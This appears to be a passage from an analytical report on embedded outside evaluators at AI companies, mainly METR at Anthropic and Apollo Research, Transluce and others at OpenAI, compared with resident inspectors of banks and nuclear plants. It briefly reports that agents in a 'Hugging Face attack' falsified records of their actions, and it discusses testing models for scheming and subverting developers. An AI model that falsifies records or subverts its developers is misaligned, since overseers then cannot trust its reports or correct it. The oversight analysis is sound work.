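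This means inspecting the whole lab instead of one model, which Leicht also favours. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, and that the right time for a government to intervene may be long before there is a product to test. Brundage and colleagues divide such an inspection into digital systems, computing hardware and governance. An inspector who examined only the model might miss, for example, that half of the company's internal agents weren't connected to its monitoring software.

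### The promise of employee-like access

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with a continuing presence inside an AI company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a shorter arrangement, a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed permanent evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's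 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea a good one and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Leicht thinks the American government should secure this access but leave the work to independent organisations. He argues that federal agencies lack the expertise, and that any agency that acquired it might lose the job to a rival department. Evaluators already know the companies' staff, who would talk to them more freely than to a team from the National Security Agency. He also thinks that placing government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. The evaluators would investigate incidents, watch safety practices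 and warn the government of imminent danger, but only the government could give a company orders.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what evaluators could check from inside a company. The company should be able to show that it didn't reward a model in training for subverting its developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that staff would notice any reasoning about it. Evaluators can check the claim about internal use by reading logs of real work, which avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests. But the logs have to be reliable, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of what they had done.

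### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

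OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which it listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). In early December, Transluce is due to start a six-week study of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

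| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI chooses the staff and may withhold information on technical, security or trade-secret grounds | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
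| Publication | No veto, narrow removals | OpenAI may request removals, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removals, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to their colleagues.

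The rules on conversations may matter more than the number of documents. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish anything based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but if an employee reveals a problem that left no written trace, the evaluators may never be able to publish it.

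### Inspectors whom the firm cannot send away

Amodei's essay cites bank supervision as a precedent, and Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The working conditions are similar, but the legal position is very different. American bank examiners work for public agencies, and a bank can't choose them, refuse them or end their stay. Their reports are mostly confidential, so a bank has less reason to hide trade secrets from them, but the public learns much less than it can from METR.

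American nuclear power plants are a closer match in one respect, because their regulator combines a permanent presence with surprise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at each working plant. Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.70 entitles them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbids staff to tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

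Both systems have failed in places where inspectors weren't looking. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost about $6 billion. Dozens of government examiners worked in the bank, but none were stationed in that office. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate nearly through the reactor's steel lid over several years while resident inspectors were on site. Workers discovered the cavity during repairs in 2002. Inspectors can examine the lid closely only when the reactor is shut down. Rust had been clogging filters elsewhere in the building, but the inspectors hadn't traced it to its source.

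These cases show that an organisation can have inspectors in the building for years and still hide or overlook a serious problem in a part the inspectors rarely see. They don't show that resident inspectors are useless, since nobody can count the accidents and losses they prevented.

### Independence and goodwill

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks the independence and staff to be one and Anthropic can take back any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if its staff had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be.

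Leicht accepts that evaluators may become too friendly with the companies. He argues that the danger is greater while companies can choose whether to be evaluated, and that evaluators could be tougher if the government required their presence. He also suggests rotating them and having more organisations do the work, but calls the problem unsolved. Experience in bank supervision supports his caution. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from the finance professor David Beim, who found its examiners too deferential to banks, even though the banks had no power to dismiss them.

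The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how dependence on a company can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An inspector with a legal right to the transcripts could have demanded them on the first day without worrying about being invited back.

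Employees depend on the company's goodwill too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what a spokesperson called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed them, its remaining staff may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem. METR has asked companies to allow private interviews, which would help only if staff believe the company can't find out who said what.

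Some evaluators also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. In an open letter, evaluators ask that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Industry money isn't always a problem. The agencies that employ nuclear inspectors and bank examiners collect fees from the firms they supervise, but those firms can't switch to a friendlier inspector, as an AI company can.

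### Secrets, security and too much to read

AI companies worry that evaluators could take their methods to rivals. The Indian Express reports that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. But a trade secret may also be evidence of a risk. For example, Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR. This may not usually matter, but if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, METR would need to know this to judge whether staff would notice the model planning to deceive them.

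Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This is sound, and banks already share secrets with examiners under similar restrictions. For material too sensitive even for this arrangement, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise it for the auditors, but the auditors would then have to trust a summary they can't compare with the original.

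Security is a stronger reason for limits, since anyone with an employee's access could steal a model or be tricked into helping someone else steal it. Requiring evaluators to use company computers on company premises reduces this risk, but it may also let the company see what they search for. Meta discovered the Japanese regulators' informal test from searches of its own Ad Library. A company that knew which logs its evaluators had opened could clean up related logs before the evaluators read them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this. Evaluators could still keep their searches private by copying large blocks of logs at regular intervals and searching them on a computer that the company can't monitor, though that computer would have to stay on the premises. The Indian Express says that having company employees observe the evaluators was under discussion, which would make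 it impossible to keep searches private and discourage staff from speaking openly.

Evaluators with access to everything may not have time to read it all. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasts METR's team with the rotating groups of examiners at large banks and expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up. METR and Redwood had the same problem at OpenAI, where they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. In their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they warned that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Six people can usefully investigate a few claims in depth, but they can't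 vouch for a whole company.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. METR can publish criticism that may embarrass Anthropic into making changes, but it lacks the power of a nuclear regulator, which can shut a plant down. By November, Amodei himself was proposing principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

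### Why permanent evaluators still need surprise

Permanent evaluators can inspect anything they already have access to, such as a log, on any day and without notice. Some American hospitals improved only while surveyors were there, but a company can't wait for permanent evaluators to leave. The evaluators can't surprise the company, though, when they need its permission. When Transluce requests another set of records, OpenAI learns what Transluce wants to look at before deciding whether to agree. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list.

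A company with something to hide could also move it out of the evaluators' usual view. Suppose it has 100 teams and the evaluators follow ten of them closely. If one of the other 90 starts to run agents without monitoring, the evaluators may never find out. Now suppose they may also visit three of those 90 teams each month, chosen at random and without notice, and that they recognise the problem whenever they visit the right team. Their chance of finding it within a year is

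1 − (87/90)<sup>12</sup>,

or about 33 per cent. With nine visits a month, it rises to 72 per cent. If ten of the 90 teams run unmonitored agents, three visits a month are enough to find at least one of them within a year about 99 per cent of the time. Random visits are therefore a good way to discover widespread habits and a poor way to find a single hidden project, for which the evaluators would do better to follow tips from staff or unexplained use of computing power.

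The company and the evaluators would have to agree on this right in advance. The agreement could list every system and team, name the few exceptions and let the evaluators inspect anything else immediately. The company could later dispute what the evaluators may publish, but it couldn't delay the inspection. A government official with the necessary security clearance could inspect the exceptions instead, such as a new model's architecture.

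Evaluators who don't work at the company every day should also make some of the visits. Florida inspectors reported more violations in restaurants that were new to them, and an evaluator who has spent a year in the same office may stop noticing things that would alarm a stranger. A second organisation that visited unannounced could check the company and find what the resident team had missed.
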